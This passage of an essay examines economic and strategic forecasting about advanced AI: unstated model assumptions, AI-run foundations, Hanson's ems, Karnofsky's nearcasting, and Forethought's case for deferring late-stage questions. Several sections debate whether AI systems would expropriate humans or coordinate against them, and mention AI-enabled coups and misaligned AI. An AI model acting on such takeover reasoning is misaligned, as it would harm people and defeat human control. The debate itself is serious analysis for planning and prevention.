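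He uses a calculation to show how leaving assumptions unstated can hide how unlikely a result is. If a result depends on ten unstated assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. That figure requires the assumptions to be independent. If all ten depended on whether people stay in control of AI, the chance could be close to 60%. The chance is also higher for a conclusion that needs fewer of the assumptions. If it needed only three, the chance that they all hold would be 22% even if they were independent.

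Comparative advantage is his example of a familiar idea whose meaning changes. Economists often argue that people will keep finding work even if machines are better at everything, because a better worker's time is limited and is best spent on the most valuable tasks. But an owner who can start another copy of an AI system faces no such limit. Suppose the system writes a report in one hour and a person needs five. If the system's hour would otherwise earn $200, it is worth paying the person up to $40 an hour. But if another copy costs ten cents an hour to run, the person's work is worth only two cents an hour. The theory is true in both cases, but nobody would hire the person for two cents an hour. Which case applies depends on whether computing stays scarce, as does Restrepo's prediction about wages.

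Replies to Kulveit were divided. One economist who models growth with AI agreed with him, writing that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and journal editors prefer to avoid risk, so small changes to an accepted model are much easier to publish, even if the results are irrelevant. Another reader asked for a model whose conclusions actually fail. He pointed out that predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share don't fail just because some AI systems are consumers. He thought Kulveit's complaints amounted to two risks, that AI might turn against people and that law and markets might break down, and that a short disclaimer could cover both.

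### Income that reaches nobody

Kulveit answered with a case where neither of those things happens. A wealthy philanthropist sets up a foundation to make scientific progress and puts AI systems in charge, because human trustees would be less reliable. The foundation does research, keeps the patents and reinvests the income. It does exactly what its founder wanted and obeys the law, but its income never reaches any person.

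Most economic models leave out such owners and assume that firms' profits belong to people, who eventually spend them. Suppose foundations of this kind start with 1% of all capital, people own the other 99%, and both earn 20% a year. If people spend half of their returns and the foundations reinvest all of theirs, human wealth grows by 10% a year and the foundations' wealth by 20%. The foundations would then own half of all capital after about 53 years. This would not be a catastrophe, since people would be over 150 times richer than at the start. But a model that counted all capital income as human income would by then overstate people's capital income by a factor of two.

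The critical reader's point about growth still holds in this example, because the economy grows quickly, but conclusions about who benefits fail. The same problem affects gross domestic product, which statisticians calculate by adding up spending on final goods and services. They would count the foundations' new laboratories just as they count hospitals. If GDP rose from 100 to 1,000 while human consumption fell from 80 to 60, the accounts would be correct, but anyone who read them as a measure of welfare would be badly misled. Statistical offices could reduce this problem by publishing human consumption separately.

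Even human consumption is a good guide to welfare only if people's wants are their own. Economists usually take preferences as given. Kulveit compares people among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can change what she wants by persuading her, giving her new experiences or just pointing out consequences. Societies protect children from some kinds of influence for this reason, and he thinks adults might need similar protection. If so, economic arguments could no longer assume free choice between competent adults.

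Unstable preferences could also undermine the popular forecast that people will always pay extra for a human teacher or musician. Such tastes have changed before without any manipulation. The economist Tom Cunningham notes in *Taking AGI Literally* that people once relied on local tailors, musicians and furniture-makers, and now buy from catalogues and listen to recordings. Companies selling the machine-made version would have reason to speed up the next such shift.

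### Governments that don't need workers

The models that end in redistribution assume a government that answers to its citizens. One theory is that such governments arose because industry depended on many workers who could easily organise, which forced elites to share power with them. If AI makes those workers unnecessary, they could lose their political power as well as their wages.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They argue that power can come from being necessary for production but also from being able to destroy things, and that AI might spread that ability widely, for example by making viruses easier to engineer. They hope societies could find a less dangerous way to keep power widely shared, much as people started going to the gym when they no longer got exercise from physical work.

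Kulveit wrote in reply that engineered viruses kill people, so a state has less to fear from them as it comes to run more on machines. A self-interested state would also want to reduce the danger posed by a population with that kind of leverage. He seems right that the threat of violence is a poor foundation for democracy. Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison, since their governments rely less on their citizens' labour. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The institutions a country has when its workers stop being necessary may therefore matter a great deal.

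### Will anyone still own anything?

Trammell and Patel's main claim is that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to the heirs of those who are richest when machines replace workers. In early 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Dos Capital* that this conclusion depends on several conditions their essay leaves implicit: people survive and thrive, they remain the main owners of capital, they invest sensibly even though AI systems far outthink them, and everyone respects property claims, however large. He calls the conclusion "basic math" if all these conditions hold, but he doesn't expect them to. He also finds it odd that an essay calling for aggressive taxes on wealth treats property as inviolable.

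Trammell and Patel could fairly answer that their claim holds only if owning capital still means anything, since they present the essay as exploring what follows from its premises. But they also advise readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible. Whether to act on that advice now depends on how likely the premises are, and Kulveit puts the probability of the essay's central assumptions at about one in a hundred. He accepts narrow models with a stated scope but objects when people quote narrow models as forecasts.

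The best argument that property would survive comes from Guive Assadi, who wants AI systems to have property rights of their own. In *The case for AI property rights*, he points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution, take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and investment would collapse. Russian production did collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave ours alone. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan (2026), he added that this would hold even if AI systems wanted nothing from people, because robbing humans who lived entirely off their investments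 would still damage capital markets.

Biologists have a simple model of why even animals respect ownership. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to whoever holds it and losing a fight subtracts 30. A challenger with an even chance of winning can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so it does better to leave the territory to whoever got there first. A reader of the post *on owning galaxies* defended property by mentioning that wolves in tracking collars have turned back at the borders of other packs' territories. But the model's result depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. At a 90% chance of winning, the challenger can expect a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so it does better to attack unless attacking brings other losses of at least 6.

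Assadi argues that an AI system would lose too much by taking people's property, because other AI systems would fear being next. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that they would have no reason to fear this, just as people who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't decide he is a thief and refuse to trade with him. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new system that they all trust, so they wouldn't need to judge one another by how they had treated people. The page also compares human ownership of an AI economy to a city whose laws put mice in charge, and argues that we can be confident such an arrangement would end without knowing how.

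History partly supports each side. Assadi observes that even the Mongols and the conquistadors didn't seize everything, and that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon. But a state protects the ice-cream seller, and it isn't clear who would protect humanity. Zvi notes that groups that lost power but kept a large share of wealth have often lost the wealth too, while everyone else's property remained secure. Such cases suggest that seizing property from a clearly marked group does little to make others fear they will be next, and humans would be a very clearly marked group.

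Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI system pulls far ahead of everyone else, if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they come to see themselves as one side and people as the other. He names the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a far more powerful society suddenly met an isolated one, as the most likely case in which taking everything was rational for the colonisers. His argument therefore relies on a gradual transition in which many different AI systems work within human firms. He puts the chance of a rapid software-driven explosion at only 5–10%, but this is a personal judgement from data he calls extremely noisy.

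Owners could also lose their wealth while the law remained intact. *on owning galaxies* argues that an AI system far cleverer than its trading partners could find legally binding ways to get them to sign everything away. A model that assumes property is secure would then mispredict who ends up rich, even if courts still enforced property rights. But a reader of the same post argued that money might well keep its value if AI systems kept following their developers' written specifications, since the people in charge would mostly be rich and hardly anybody would have time to replace the existing order.

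### Ordinary economics in a strange world

Standard economic models can predict extraordinary growth, which people who complain that economists imagine too ordinary a future often overlook. Cunningham supposes that the world starts with 100 million AI systems, each able to do any human job, and that their number doubles every year. In a textbook model where labour receives two-thirds of income, doubling all labour without adding capital multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59%. Once capital catches up, output roughly doubles every year until land, energy or minerals run short. Cunningham thinks that many economists who predict modest effects do so because they expect AGI to be decades away. If so, they and the alarmed technologists disagree more about the model's inputs than about the model itself.

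Hanson has taken this approach further than anyone. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes one change in technology, that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software, which he calls an "em", before they understand minds well enough to redesign them. He derives everything else from standard findings. He uses physics and engineering to work out how ems' hardware would be cooled and where ems would live, economics to work out what they would earn, and research on human workers to work out how firms would select and manage them. He reasons that findings about people should mostly still apply because ems would be copies of people.

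His result about wages follows from how quickly ems can be copied. Suppose running an em costs $3 an hour in hardware, energy and rent, and employers pay $30. Anyone who runs another copy makes $27 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to a little above $3. Human wages can stay far above the cost of food because raising and training another worker takes about twenty years, whereas adding an em takes only as long as adding a computer. Wages could therefore be close to subsistence in an economy growing faster than any in history, and people whose brains were never scanned would have to live on what they owned.

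Vinge, who had written of an opaque wall across the future, admired an earlier, shorter version of this work. According to Hanson, Vinge wrote that the focus on economics produced "spectacular insights" and avoided much of the distracting weirdness, though some still leaked in.

The book's starting point now looks unlikely, because AI companies have built very capable systems without scanning anybody's brain, and a language model isn't a copy of a worker whom psychologists have studied. A deeper problem is that the competition the book describes would undermine its assumption that research on human workers applies to ems. Competition strong enough to push wages down to running costs would also reward anyone who edited an em to need less rest or mind boredom less. After enough of these edits, the research would no longer describe ems. The book also makes hundreds of specific predictions, which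 are unlikely to all be true even if each is reasonable.

Most of these objections don't undermine the wage result. It doesn't depend on brain scans or human psychology, so it applies to any worker that somebody can copy cheaply. It does require competition, though, and a government that licensed copies, or a single company that owned them all, could keep the price of their work well above $3. Hanson's claims about ems' working habits and social lives have much less support.

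### Which parts of a model last longest

These cases suggest a rough ordering of the parts of a model, from the most durable to the least:

1. **Physical limits and accounting identities.** Zvi agrees with Hanson that the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics will probably still bind, against a critic who compared today's forecasters to people in 1850 who couldn't imagine an economy without coal, because physicists know far more now than they did then. Identities such as "all shares of income add up to 100%" hold by definition, although what they tell us about welfare can change.
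2. **Selection and incentives among competing agents.** The wage result belongs here, and it lasts only while there are several agents and something scarce.
3. **Institutions.** Property and elections last as long as those who could overturn them have reasons not to. Pace and the balance of power affect those reasons, as the argument over expropriation shows.
4. **Fitted parameters.** Houston's 93% was accurate and would have been worthless after one announcement.

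The ordering has exceptions. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed within its usual range through world wars, new tax systems and changes of government, so this fitted number has outlasted many institutions. In 1939 Keynes called its stability one of the most surprising and best-established facts in economic statistics. Trammell and Patel's explanation is that production needed both workers and machines, which would no longer be true if machines could produce without workers. So for any stable number, it helps to ask what has kept it stable and how long that cause is likely to last.

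Trammell and Patel's claim about heirs can serve as a test, because it contains parts of every kind.

| Part of the claim | Kind | How well it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that keeps growing fastest ends up as nearly all capital | Arithmetic | Certain |
| Owners who save most and take the right risks pull ahead | Selection | Well, while many owners compete |
| Courts protect owners and let them leave wealth to their children | Institution | Disputed |
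| Rich families save more and earn higher returns than other owners | Fitted to past data on people | Badly |

The two durable parts imply that capital will gather with whoever accumulates it fastest, but not that this will be anyone's heirs. An AI-run foundation that never dies, never divides its estate and never spends on luxuries would overtake even the most careful family. The essay comes close to this conclusion when it predicts that a growing share of income will go to trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly. A parent who buys shares in AI companies for distant descendants is relying mainly on the bottom half of the table. The pension ministry would face a similar problem if it paid pensions from a fund of shares instead of a tax on wages. It would depend less on labour's share of income, but it would need courts that still protected shareholders in 2061.

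## Why let near-term models steer and leave later questions for later?

The ministry can learn a good deal this year about 2028, but it can't find out whether courts will still protect shareholders in 2061. Several people who expect AI to transform the world therefore think planners should concentrate on the near period and leave much of the rest to people who will know more.

Karnofsky came to a version of this view through grant-making. Although he considered AI important, he found it hard to say which grants would help, because many actions that look useful under one account of how AI will develop look harmful under another. For example, someone who mainly fears losing control of AI systems will want AI companies to slow down, but someone more worried that a reckless company or government will develop powerful AI first may want the careful companies to hurry. A funder choosing between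 these approaches needs to know how serious each danger is, which is hard to judge for a technology that might be decades away.

### Suppose it happens soon

In 2022 Karnofsky proposed making such questions easier by *nearcasting*, which means assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's and asking what people should do. In the simplest version, AI companies build this AI soon, with methods like the ones they already use. A nearcaster therefore avoids most of the guesses that someone forecasting 2050 has to make, such as which companies exist, how they train their systems and which laws they have to obey.

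The ministry's economists could nearcast too, by assuming that AI able to do nearly all office work goes on sale in 2028, with today's tax code, pension funds and parliament still in place. They would then ask what they would wish they had done in 2026. Without needing any view about 2061, they might find that revenue from wage taxes could fall faster than parliament can pass a replacement, and decide to draft the replacement now.

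Karnofsky claimed three benefits for the method and called them all speculative. One is that it gives people a starting point. Once they know what they would do if AI arrived in today's world, they can ask how the real world will differ by then and adjust the plan.

Nearcasting also draws attention to worlds where people have little time to react. If AI arrives soon, the world will have changed less, so the nearcaster's assumptions will be closer to the truth. Fewer people will have prepared, so each person's preparation will matter more. Suppose a planner thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in three years and an 80% chance of arriving in thirty, and that the same number of people prepare for it every year. People will then do ten times as much preparation in the slow case. If the value of an extra hour of work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work, an hour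 today is worth ten times as much in the fast case. Weighted by probability, the fast case accounts for about 71% of the value of that hour.

That calculation leaves out whether anyone can act on the work in time. A reform that takes five years to pass won't help if AI arrives in three, so a planner whose options are all slow should give more weight to the later date.

Finally, people can repeat a nearcast as the world changes and see how their conclusions change. Karnofsky suspected that they would learn more by repeatedly asking what to do if transformative AI were imminent than by refining one answer for a world where it is thirty years away. He didn't consider this even a good way to learn, but he knew of few alternatives. If the ministry's nearcasts in 2026, 2027 and 2028 all recommend the same tax reform, the recommendation probably doesn't depend on details that changed in between.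 It may still be wrong, because the same economists could repeat a mistake each year.

### A company one year from the goal

Karnofsky's nearcast is about an imaginary AI company called Magma, which he borrowed from an analysis by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could, within about a year, build AI capable of automating scientific and technological research. They train it, roughly speaking, by approving or disapproving of what it does on a wide range of tasks, and they can't see much of what goes on inside it. They can hold a system back for six to twenty-four months without a competitor releasing a less safe one, either because they have a lead or because their rivals are equally cautious. AI already has many commercial uses, but economic growth isn't above 30% a year, Karnofsky's threshold for explosive growth.

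These details affect what is worth doing. In six to twenty-four months, Magma could run a three-month safety test at least twice but could not finish a five-year research programme. People who want to help Magma should therefore start the slow research now and have short tests ready. If a rival were only a week behind, Magma wouldn't have time even for the short tests, and an agreement between the two companies would be worth more than a better test. Planners can check the assumption about rivals against the real industry each year, which they can't do with a claim about AI companies in 2060.

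Karnofsky noted that if transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much like today's, the world is about to change very abruptly. He expected the transition to be faster than most people imagine, but not quite this fast, and he named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, and explosive growth by his definition is ten times faster. If the growth rate doubled every year, it would pass 6%, 12% and 24% first, so the ministry would have three budgets in which to notice the change, but in the Magma scenario it might have none.

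He kept the scenario partly because one large decision is easier to picture than many small ones. He hoped to work out what Magma should do with a single very powerful system, then extend the answer to a company deciding, for the twentieth time that year, whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous. This extension may be harder than it sounds. If each of twenty releases has a 1% risk of causing a disaster, the total risk for the year is about 18%. A board that would probably reject an 18% risk in a single vote might still accept a 1% risk twenty times. A planner who has studied only the single large decision may not think to check whether anyone is tracking the total.

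So far, AI has entered research gradually. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting large productivity gains, although no system could yet automate research outright. This fits the gradual change Karnofsky expected better than the sudden change in his scenario. Conclusions that depend on a sudden change, such as the need to have every safeguard ready before a single launch, therefore deserve less weight than those that would also hold in a slower transition.

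### What the name promises

Karnofsky adapted the name "nearcasting" from "nowcasting", citing FiveThirtyEight's "Now-Cast", which estimated who would win an election if it were held that day. One reader objected that the new name makes the method sound more proven than it is. Election analysts and meteorologists can reasonably extend their methods a little because they have a record of successful forecasts and find out fairly quickly when they are wrong, but nearcasters have no such record and get very little feedback. The reader suggested calling the method "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA.

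The objection is right about the name, because an election analyst can compare decades of polls with the votes that followed, while a nearcaster has no earlier case of transformative AI to study. It is a weaker objection to the method, which is useful for finding things to prepare for even if its conclusions are poor forecasts. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and thought its conclusions would deserve far less trust than those of good natural science. He defended the work because he thought people do too little of it. He also thought many valuable innovations had come from people who tried to be reasonable about a neglected question without worrying whether their method had a good record.

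A nearcaster still has to judge which parts of a scenario are too specific to rely on. Karnofsky compared this to the weather. We can reasonably predict that average temperatures will rise over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. He was more comfortable predicting what a technology will be able to do at a given price than which products people will use. The spread of self-driving cars, for example, is hard to predict because it depends on regulators and markets as well as engineering. The ministry's tax revenue depends on accountants' jobs, but by this standard the ministry can be more confident that software will be able to do an accountant's work for $5 an hour than that accountants will lose their jobs by 2029.

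### Work that others will do better later

Nearcasting is a way of answering questions about AI, but researchers also have to decide which questions to answer. In *Which questions can’t we punt?*, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, make a "just-in-time" argument for deferring questions, which they call "punting."

AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI, has more open questions than researchers have time to work on. At some point AI systems will do much of this research, and more people will take an interest, so research capacity will be far larger. An extra month of work today on a question that can wait until then may be worth a hundredth as much as it seems, or less, because it will be a tiny part of the total. On this argument, today's researchers should work mainly on decisions that people will have to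 make before the extra capacity arrives. They can also try to make that capacity arrive sooner or work better.

The Forethought researchers also assume some continuity in AI progress, so that small transformations tend to happen before the corresponding large ones. If AI jumped straight from its present level to superintelligence, people could face the hardest decisions just as AI became able to help with them, or before.

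For concreteness, they end the early period a month or two after capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, to allow time for the new capacity to produce something. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the central guess implies that capacity doubles every nine months. The range implies doubling times from under three months to twenty-seven months.

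This range is too wide to plan around. The order in which AI improves at different kinds of work may matter more than the date. People will have AI's help with most of the difficult decisions if AI systems become good at strategy before they transform industry, but will have to deal with much of the transformation on their own if strategy comes last.

The researchers contrast their approach with three others they see. Some people think the strategy is settled and only the details of execution remain. Others try to think about the whole future and work on whatever will eventually matter most. A third group feels too clueless to set priorities and follows its curiosity. The researchers think each approach has its place, but they want more people to ask what human minds need to understand over the next few years.

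### How far ahead to look

Anyone who wants to end the early period in a good position needs some idea of what a good position is, so even this argument requires looking further ahead. The researchers would look as far as a medium-term "foresight horizon", and they suggest studying the time from the end of the early period until the world economy is perhaps a hundred times larger. They expect the large majority of future change to come after that, but think those later changes are more likely to be too far away to reason about reliably.

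The date of such a limit depends on the speed of growth. A hundredfold increase would take about 156 years at 3% a year, about 18 years at 30%, and less than 7 if output doubled every year. Researchers can estimate the forecast horizon by comparing old forecasts with a baseline, but nobody has measured the foresight horizon. The hundredfold figure is a judgement about where reasoning stops being trustworthy.

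The researchers doubt that people can, in practice, work out what to do in 2026 by reasoning backwards from a good end state, asking what kind of world would lead to it, what would lead to that world, and so on. The later world would be very different from ours, and people would have a vast range of options in each era along the way, so trustworthy conclusions are hard to reach. Bostrom's track hypothesis faces this difficulty, since a mistake by the builders of superintelligence could lead to an end state that nobody had listed.

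The researchers would instead look for features of the world at the end of the early period that make later events more likely to go well. Their examples are how power is distributed, whether people have used up a critical resource, and which institutions have survived. This can lead to the same advice as reasoning backwards, because someone who accepts the track hypothesis would also pay attention to who controls the companies that build AI. This approach needs fewer assumptions than reasoning backwards, but it still needs some about the distant future. A person who wants power to be widely shared in 2031 presumably believes this will lead to better outcomes long afterwards, which is a vague forecast beyond the foresight horizon.

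### What to put off

The Forethought researchers would assume that a late-stage question can wait unless somebody gives a specific reason why it can't. Many researchers justify working on a topic by arguing that it is important and that few others study it, but the Forethought researchers don't think this is enough for late-stage questions. The table shows how they would divide the work in seven fields.

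| Field | Leave for later | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead to later rules |
| Alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) | Plans for agents whose intelligence has no limit | Making near-term systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very advanced AI would make possible | Defences against nearer-term coups |
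| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Rough study of what might happen in the medium term |
| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems that can make deals will exist before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves | When AI systems might matter morally |
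| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other) | Most detailed arguments | Basic concepts, and cases where it might matter early |

Work on basic concepts is an exception to leaving later questions for later in several fields. The researchers think AI systems might be able to do research with existing concepts before they are good at inventing new ones. If so, a better concept developed in 2026 could help a very large number of AI researchers later. One reader was sceptical because foundational work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. Those are good reasons to expect much of it to fail, but they may also make it hard to automate, which is why the researchers want people to start early.

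They would also spend a little time on questions they mean to defer, because a quick first answer provides some protection if a question needs answering sooner than they expected.

A post called *the future will be weirder than that* takes nearly the opposite view. It criticises a list of proposed projects for helping animals as AI advances, including workshops on how to use AI and AI tools for finding grants. The author writes that not all of these are bad ideas, but "they have an expiration date", because AI is getting easier to use and nobody will need a workshop once it surpasses human workers. The author would rather see proposals about superintelligence than about the probably short period before AGI.

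A workshop that saves a charity a thousand hours before 2028 may be worth its cost even if it is useless in 2029. The criticism that such projects expire is stronger against people who expect them to improve the world after AGI, because the saved time will do that only if the charity uses it for something with lasting effects. The Forethought researchers could accept this and still disagree about what to do instead. They expect AI systems to be much better than today's researchers at studying superintelligence, so they would defer most of the work that the post's author prefers.

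### Why deferral is a discount

If researchers could be certain that AI help would arrive in time, they would have little reason to work on late-stage questions now. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated what follows if they are uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will do no appreciable work on it. If the help arrives, an extra hour today keeps less than 1% of its value. If the help doesn't arrive, the hour keeps its full value. Taking 1% as the upper limit, the expected value is

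0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

or about half of what it would be if AI were never going to help. If the chance of help is 90%, the same calculation gives 0.109, a cut of about nine-tenths.

Halving the value of a project often won't change which project is best. The commenter pointed out that a person's best option in one category can easily be more than twice as good as their best option in another. For example, a lawyer might be three times as useful working on space treaties as on election security, ignoring AI help. If there is a 50% chance that AI will help with the treaties, working on them is still about 1.5 times as valuable, so the lawyer should stay with them. If the chance is 90%, it is only about a third as valuable, and the lawyer should switch to election security.

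The commenter also asked how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming logarithmic returns. This is the same assumption as in the example of AI arriving in three or thirty years. If x hours of work on a question are worth w ln x, where w is its discounted importance, then an extra hour is worth w/x. The best division makes an extra hour equally valuable on every question:

w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂

Hours should therefore be proportional to w. A late-stage question should get about half as much work as an equally important early one if the chance of later help is 50%, and about a tenth as much if that chance is 90%. The next table applies this to a hundred researchers who have one early and one late question of equal importance.

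| Chance of later AI help | Value of an extra hour on the late question | Researchers on the early question | Researchers on the late question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 66 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 90 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 98 | 2 |

Late-stage work would get a larger share of effort if there were more late questions than early ones. For example, if ten late questions and one early question were all equally important, and each late question had a 90% chance of help, the late questions would together get slightly more effort than the early one. That is much more effort than a quick first answer would take. The chance of help reduces the value of late-stage work but doesn't rule it out.

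The commenter acknowledged that the result might depend on assuming either overwhelming help or none. Suppose instead that AI systems are equally likely to do no work on the question, ten times as much as people, or a hundred times as much. With logarithmic returns, an extra hour keeps all of its value in the first case, one-eleventh in the second, and about 1% in the third. The average is 0.37, and nearly all of it comes from the first case. If AI systems did as much work as people in that case instead of none, the average would fall to 0.20. Planners therefore need to know how likely AI is to do almost none of the work, but not whether it will eventually do ten times or a hundred times as much as people.

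Logarithmic returns also favour spreading effort across many questions, because they make the first hours on each one extremely valuable. That may be realistic for a neglected question where a week of reading reveals the main considerations. But some questions need a team for a year before they yield anything useful, and a tenth of a team might achieve nothing. In that case, staffing one late-stage project properly and dropping several others would be better than giving each a tenth of what it needs.

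### Worlds where the help doesn't arrive

One of the Forethought researchers replied that the mathematics was right but that a discount might be the wrong way to think about it. The researcher argued that if today's work on a late-stage question matters mainly in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive in time, people should imagine those worlds specifically and ask how much influence they would have there. The researcher expected such worlds to go significantly worse than others, but was unsure whether people today have more influence over them or less.

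The answer could change the discount a lot. Help might fail to arrive because one company kept its best AI systems to itself. If that company also ignored outside advice, a paper on space treaties might have only a fifth of the influence that the simple calculation assumes. At a 50% chance of help, the paper's value would then fall to about a tenth of the undiscounted estimate instead of half. Help might also fail to arrive because events moved too quickly, and hurried officials might adopt whatever plan was already available. If this tripled the paper's influence, the paper would be worth about 1.5 times the undiscounted estimate.

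People may also be able to influence whether AI help arrives. Suppose society has an 80% chance of handling a problem well with AI help and a 30% chance without it, and the chance of help is 50%. Raising the chance of help by one percentage point would raise the overall chance of success by half a point. Raising the chance of success without AI from 30% to 31% would do the same, because that improvement matters only if help doesn't arrive. If the chance of help were already 90%, raising it by another point would still add half a point to the overall chance of success, but the same one-point improvement in the chance without AI would add only a tenth of a point. It would then be better to work on securing help, unless gaining a point there were more than five times as hard as gaining a point in the chance of success without AI.

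Another reader wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all if so much of the plan is to leave that research to future AI systems, or whether it should concentrate on making the handover go well. But the same reader noted that employers find it easier to hire for work they know how to do. Similarly, people who have tried to answer some late-stage questions themselves may be better at automating the work and recognising a good answer.

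The Forethought researcher and the commenter also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that help will arrive. The commenter thought a probability above 90% was hard to justify for most questions. Outsiders might not have access to the best AI systems, and those systems might improve at engineering well before philosophy. People might also need an answer earlier than expected because persuading others takes time.

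The Forethought researcher thought probabilities above 90% were often reasonable. A singularity would bring enormous progress in many areas, and some things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. Before the industrial revolution, for example, people could reasonably have predicted that the world would gain much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

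That example works because going to the moon was so much harder than thinking about it. Nuclear weapons are a less reassuring precedent. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938 and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, but strategists developed most of the theory of nuclear deterrence afterwards. Deferring a question therefore seems safest when acting on it requires far more advanced technology than thinking about it does. Dividing up galaxies easily meets this condition, but a coup that relies on AI systems only slightly better than today's doesn't. Researchers who assumed a 90% chance of timely help with that problem would probably be too optimistic.

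The ministry's work on pensions contains both kinds of question. Its successors can decide whether to tax wages, capital or computing in the 2050s, and they will almost certainly have better data. The ministry might therefore reasonably give that question a small share of its analysts' time. But it has to set this year's contribution rate now, and its successors won't be able to go back and collect money it failed to set aside.

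## Which decisions cannot wait for better models?

Deferring a decision works if the question is still open when better advice arrives and people still have time to act on the answer. It fails if someone has locked in an answer by then, if preparing takes longer than the warning allows, or if early norms and coalitions have limited later choices.

Forethought's researchers would leave many questions for later, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which Forethought published, argues that some should be worked on now. It responds to a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that alignment is the only thing to work on now. On this view, AI systems that don't share our goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while systems that do share them will solve our other problems.

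William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse accept part of this. For example, they see limited use in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But they would work now on a challenge if it will arise before superintelligence can help with it, or if a good way of handling it will disappear before then. They would also try to get AI's help sooner and to more of the people who need it. They would mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences, because they expect both to come late.

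### A century of progress in ten years

Their case for urgency begins with how much faster AI capacity is growing than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run such systems grows about 2.5-fold, so each year companies could run about 25 times as many copies as the year before. If these trends continued until AI contributed as much to research as people do, total research effort would then grow far faster than it ever has.

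To convert effort into progress, they use a standard equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The 2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the equation already includes the effect that Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of this progress in ten years would take at least a 600-fold rise in effort, or roughly doubling it every year. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year. They calculate that this would produce over 300 years of progress in a decade, and they think at least a century's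 worth is more likely than not, even allowing for slow physical experiments.

The growth rates are less impressive than they first appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4% a year. But AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about eighteen years, so the ratio of doubling times is only about 80. A cognitive scientist who criticised the paper in 2025 pointed out that the AI figure includes better software and hardware, while the human figure leaves out the better tools people get every year. The trends also depend on one another, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving.

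The same critic saw little reason to infer research ability from test scores, and knew of no case where a language model had significantly sped up science. The examples Ord collected in 2026 make the second claim harder to defend. One of the paper's two authors agreed that a gap remains between test scores and research ability, partly because the tasks AI can't do would limit the gain. That author put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at about 40%, and thought tenfold faster progress across all technology was unlikely by 2030.

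Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that researchers do much more than reason, and that an AI system that could do their whole job could probably do most other jobs too. If so, AI would transform offices and factories at about the same time as laboratories, and officials couldn't count on AI first producing a large amount of research to help them prepare.

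MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves raise perhaps the most damaging doubt, in a footnote crediting Trammell. Some experiments must be done in sequence, so beyond a certain point extra researchers have little to do. Suppose the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise it from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about thirteen times today's rate. If effort grew steadily over the decade, progress would reach that rate only at the end. The average would be about seven times today's rate, giving about seventy years of progress in ten, or less if ideas also got harder to find.

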